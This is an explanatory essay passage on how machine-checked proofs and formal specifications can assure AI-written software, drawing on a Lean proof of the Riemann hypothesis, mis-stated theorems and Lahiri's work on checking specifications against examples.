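A machine-checked proof offers much stronger assurance than an AI reviewer's opinion, which may be wrong. Whoever writes the proof states each step in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that the step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A proof about a program can cover every possible input, including the January dates that the secretary hasn't tried, while a test covers only one.

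In November 2026, mathematicians used this method on a proof far too long to read. Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines long, in a language called Lean. One person would need about 14 years to read it at ten lines a minute and 2,000 working hours a year.

The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. As Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains, they confirmed four things:

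- The formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib is correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
- The code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported doing this.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one stated in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

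Computers did nearly all of this work. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the results for all 175,187 files, and one of the independent checkers took about 28 minutes to go through the whole proof. But people had to judge whether the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

They also had to trust the checkers. Lean's creator reports that AI systems found faults in Lean's own checker earlier in 2026 (de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Lean now comes with four additional checkers, two of which have machine-checked proofs of their reliability. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that several are used because a fault in one is unlikely to be in the others. A non-programmer can benefit from these checkers without understanding them, because experts need to establish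 only once that they are sound, and everyone can then use them.

Each new theorem, however, needs its own statement, and a small slip can change what it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for readers of such announcements, gives this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

The line means that for any whole numbers a, b and c, and any n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. It looks right but is false, because whole numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed. People would notice this mistake when nobody could prove the statement, but they wouldn't get that warning if a mistake made a statement too easy to prove.

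The formal statement may also be correct but cover less than the reader assumes. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who heard only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily assume that the main theorem had been checked.

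Just reading the statement can be a lot of work. The classification of finite simple groups, another famous theorem, now has a machine-checked proof, but its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Some of these lines define the "sporadic" groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. The Xena post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

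### Who checks the specification?

Proofs about software work in the same way, with a specification in place of the theorem's statement. Lean's website describes how Amazon uses the language for Cedar, which sets out who may access what in a computer system. Engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean and prove that the model has certain security properties. Because the proof is about the model, they then compare the model's behaviour with that of the real software on many inputs.

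A proof that no stranger can read the members' records could help the secretary. But someone has to write a specification of what to prove, and the secretary may be no more able to read it than the code. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, regards this as the central difficulty in making AI-written software reliable. An AI can turn a user's informal intention into a precise specification, and a computer can check the code against it, but only the user can say whether the specification is right.

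Suppose the AI offers to prove that every member shown in red owes a subscription. A page that never shows anyone in red meets this specification, so the secretary could accept the offer and receive a valid proof about a useless page. The specification also has to require that every member who owes a subscription appears in red, and it has to define "owes". If it defines the word by the calendar year, the faulty page still meets the specification.

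Experts make this mistake too. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the items two lists share. It required every item in the result to be in both lists, and no item to appear twice. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but an empty result satisfies both conditions, whatever the two lists contain. Changing an "if" to an "if and only if" corrected the specification and took one extra character.

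An automatic check on the specification found this error without anyone having to spot it by reading. The check uses examples with known answers:

1. The lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 should give 2, 3. The specification accepts this answer, as it should.
2. The computer changes the answer to something wrong, such as an empty list. The specification accepts this too, so it is too weak.

The secretary could supply examples for the membership page. Ana paid on 20 December, so on 2 January the page should show her in black. A specification based on the calendar year rejects this correct answer, so the secretary learns that something is wrong without reading the specification or the code. Giving examples is much like approving a test, but the proof then extends the result to every member and date. The check still depends on the examples, because the calendar-year specification can pass if none of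 them involves a payment late in the year.

A proof isn't always necessary. Lahiri describes a range of specifications, from single tests to full mathematical statements. Conditions that a program checks each time it runs fall in between. The membership page could check that nobody who has paid in the past twelve months is in red. On 1 January the page would report a problem itself, but the secretary would still have had to approve the condition beforehand.

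For some software, a good specification already exists in another form. Lahiri reports that an AI system translated the published standards for 20 network data formats into formal specifications, which another tool used to produce programs with proofs of correctness. Web applications also share requirements, such as keeping strangers out of a members' database. Experts could write a specification for that which thousands of clubs could reuse, but each club would still have to supply and approve its own rules.
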